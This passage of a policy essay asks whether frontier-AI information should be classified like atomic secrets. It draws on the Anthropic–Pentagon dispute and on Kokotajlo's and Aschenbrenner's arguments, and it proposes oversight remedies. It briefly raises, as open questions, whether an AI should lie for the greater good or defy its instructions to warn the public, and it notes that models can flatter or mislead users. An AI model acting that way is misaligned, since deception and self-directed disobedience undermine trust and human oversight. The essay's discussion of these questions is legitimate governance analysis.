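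The government had turned a disagreement about permitted uses into a question of security, and the first court to rule on the evidence found it weak. The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech.

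A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

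In April the same appeals court had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As described, this comparison leaves out the public's interest in whether the military may use AI to watch Americans.

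The Pentagon did have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. Because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces use AI. But voters can hold those officials to account only if they know what the officials have decided.

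People could follow much of the argument in this case. Lin's order quotes from three months of emails between Amodei and a Pentagon official. Retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians all filed briefs in the appeals court. Lin began an earlier decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by saying that the case touched on "an important public debate". Under the hypothetical statute, the two disputed uses would have been data about utilization. Anthropic could have refused the Pentagon in private, but it might have committed a crime by telling the public why.

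Even this unusually open dispute left a lot hidden. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its terms and cannot directly see how the military uses Claude. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company and the public might not have found out.

### Who would oversee the secrets

Under a secrecy law for AI, a few people would still see everything, and supporters could argue that those few would represent everyone else. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that role, but it mostly wanted a larger atomic program and could not show other legislators its evidence.

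The group might be even smaller for AI. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects its developer to keep it secret for some months. A few dozen people would check whether it could be trusted, and only company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He lists questions that this group would face, including these:

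- Should the AI always be honest, or should it lie when that seems to serve the greater good?
- Should it obey its official instructions even if the people giving them have become corrupt, or should it warn the public?
- If the government and the company's leaders disagree, whose side should it take?
- May the company's lawyers use it to defeat lawsuits, or its publicists to beat critics?

A security clearance would help someone check whether the AI follows its instructions, but it wouldn't give them a better claim to decide what those instructions should be. People with access may also have their own interests. *Strange Stability* (2026), an article about historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes Cold War experts who advised the government and publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers.

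Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, describes the events of June 2026 as "securitisation", a term from security studies for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers, without the usual debate and disclosure. She thinks this is happening to the question of who may use frontier models. She accepts that the models raise real security problems, but objects that a few people are settling the terms of access where others can't see them. This process also weakens the companies, because each negotiates with the government alone, and one that has just been designated a supply chain risk is poorly placed to refuse a "voluntary" request.

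### How long it would last

Atomic information often stayed secret after the reasons for secrecy had passed, and this problem could be worse with AI. A training method may give its inventor an advantage for only a year or two before others discover it or replace it with something better. Under a rule like the one for Restricted Data, the method would stay classified until an official decided to release it, perhaps decades later.

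The public also needs the information sooner. Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. The Moynihan Commission's proposed ten-year limit was ambitious for government files in 1997, but it would be far too long for frontier AI. A test result from 2026 could affect a decision about whether to release a model that year, but by 2036 it will be mostly of historical interest.

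### The case for classification

The best-known case for treating AI like atomic secrets is *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He pointed out that a finished model is just a large file. A country that stole it would get the result of an enormous investment, and a terrorist group could use it without any of the developer's safeguards. He thought training methods needed protection even sooner, because someone could pass on many of them in a short conversation. He estimated that keeping them from China could give the same advantage as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

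Aschenbrenner also explained why companies would not solve this alone. If strict security slowed one company's research by 10 percent, it would fall behind its competitors, although the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and he wanted researchers with security clearances to work in secure rooms. He argued that only the government could vet people so thoroughly and threaten leakers with prison.

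His argument about time is the most relevant to democracy. He thought a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin to make very powerful AI safe and give human decision-makers time to choose well, but a lead of one or two months would leave no room for either. If he is right, secrecy could protect public deliberation, because a careful debate about very powerful AI achieves little if a less careful rival builds it first.

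Some findings are also dangerous in themselves, such as the methods behind the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026.

Later work supports the diagnosis. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo reports that security experts at major AI labs assume China has probably penetrated the labs already. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and former government hackers, concludes that a national project would be hard to secure. But the best Chinese models are now only months behind American ones, so the long lead Aschenbrenner hoped to protect does not exist. China may have stolen American methods, as he predicted, or its researchers may have found their own. A secrecy law would have helped much more against theft than against independent discovery.

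Kokotajlo once thought openness would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn what was happening even if the American public did not. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Another reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that portraying AI as a contest between nations helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes.

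In practice Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree less than this suggests. Kokotajlo also wants to keep model weights away from terrorists, but he would tell the public what the newest systems can do and publish each developer's safety case, a document explaining why the developer thinks its models are not endangering people. He thinks these disclosures would do little to help China race faster. Aschenbrenner's precautions mostly concern buildings, networks and the people who handle weights and methods, and none requires hiding a behavior specification or a model's failure rate. Protecting secrets conflicts with informing the public when a safety case has to explain a secret training method to be convincing.

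A government could also improve security without a secrecy law. According to the talk *Security*, an industry task force of about 40 people wants to give American labs the option of the highest level of protection within three years. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow AI research, including safety research. Companies may therefore not adopt it voluntarily, and Aschenbrenner's point about competition is a good argument for requiring them to protect their weights. But a law can do this without forbidding everyone else to discuss what the weights contain.

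### What is different from 1946

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. They are popular in Washington, where in 2024 a congressional commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project, and the Energy Secretary later described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But only the president can launch nuclear weapons, whereas the head of a company can decide to release an AI model. The harm also happens differently, because it comes from many people misusing the model after its release.

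In 1946 the government held nearly all the important facts about the atom, whereas private companies hold most of the facts about AI and already hide weights, training methods and many test results for commercial reasons. Classification might give officials and some legislators more information than they have now. But officials, rather than companies, would decide what the public could learn, and a company that wanted to be open would need their permission.

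The number of users probably matters more. Citizens could not test an atomic bomb themselves, but more than a billion people can use AI systems and see what they refuse to do and whether they flatter or mislead. Users can also compare this behavior with the published specifications. No law could hide the behavior while the products were on sale. But the public can't test models that companies use only internally or versions built for the military, and those may raise the hardest questions about whom AI should serve.

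Anyone can also download the weights of strong foreign models. Hurel notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Singapore's national program builds on them. An American secrecy law could not recall these models. Researchers in Singapore could publish detailed studies of Qwen, while Americans would need permission to publish on models made in California. Hurel expects American restrictions to push more countries toward non-American models, which would also make the secrecy less effective.

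A subject-wide rule would probably narrow the debate without closing it. People would still argue about the chatbots they use, but they would know very little about unreleased and military systems. Similarly, Americans in the 1950s could measure fallout but did not know how many bombs their country had.

### Remedies

If Congress classified some AI information anyway, a narrow definition of what is secret would probably help most. It could list weights, particular training methods and the dangerous details of weapons tests, and leave everything else open. Oscar Ruebhausen proposed something similar for atomic data in 1953. Some cases would be difficult because, for example, training a model to judge its own answers against written principles is both a technique and a decision about values. Congress could let developers keep their efficient methods for doing this secret but require them to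 publish the principles.

Secrecy would have to expire quickly, perhaps after a year unless an official gave a written reason to renew it. The NSA's review of its patent secrecy orders in the late 1970s suggests that deadlines make officials reconsider whether secrecy is still needed. But a debate about whether to release a model may last only weeks, so a prompt public summary of failure rates and incidents would be more useful than the complete file a year later.

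Publishing the government's criteria would do little harm to security. Hurel wants the government to publish what triggers a review and what a company must do to become a trusted partner, even if the details of the tests stay secret. She also asks whether the 30 days of early government access are the minimum a review needs or just the period negotiators could agree on. Published criteria would let citizens decide openly which kinds of facts may be secret, as Dennis Thompson recommends.

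Someone independent would have to check how officials apply the criteria. The research centers Mingyan Liu suggests in her Federation of American Scientists proposal don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. But the centers work under contract to the Pentagon, so they would be less independent when the military was the customer.

Legislators with clearances could check what the executive branch claims about a model. To avoid another Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Congress would need to choose skeptics as well as supporters, draw them from several committees, and let them publish their disagreements. Even then, a senator without a clearance would have to take a colleague's word, as McMahon warned in 1949.

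Employees also need legal protection, since they may be the first to learn that a company or agency is breaking its own rules. Kokotajlo fears that a president who had joined a secret project would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. He wants companies to let their staff comment publicly on safety cases without approval, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, but more people could point out its mistakes.

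Under a secrecy law, many of those comments could be crimes unless the law protected them. The law would also have to stop an agency from classifying complaints about its own conduct, which the Energy Department did in 1979.
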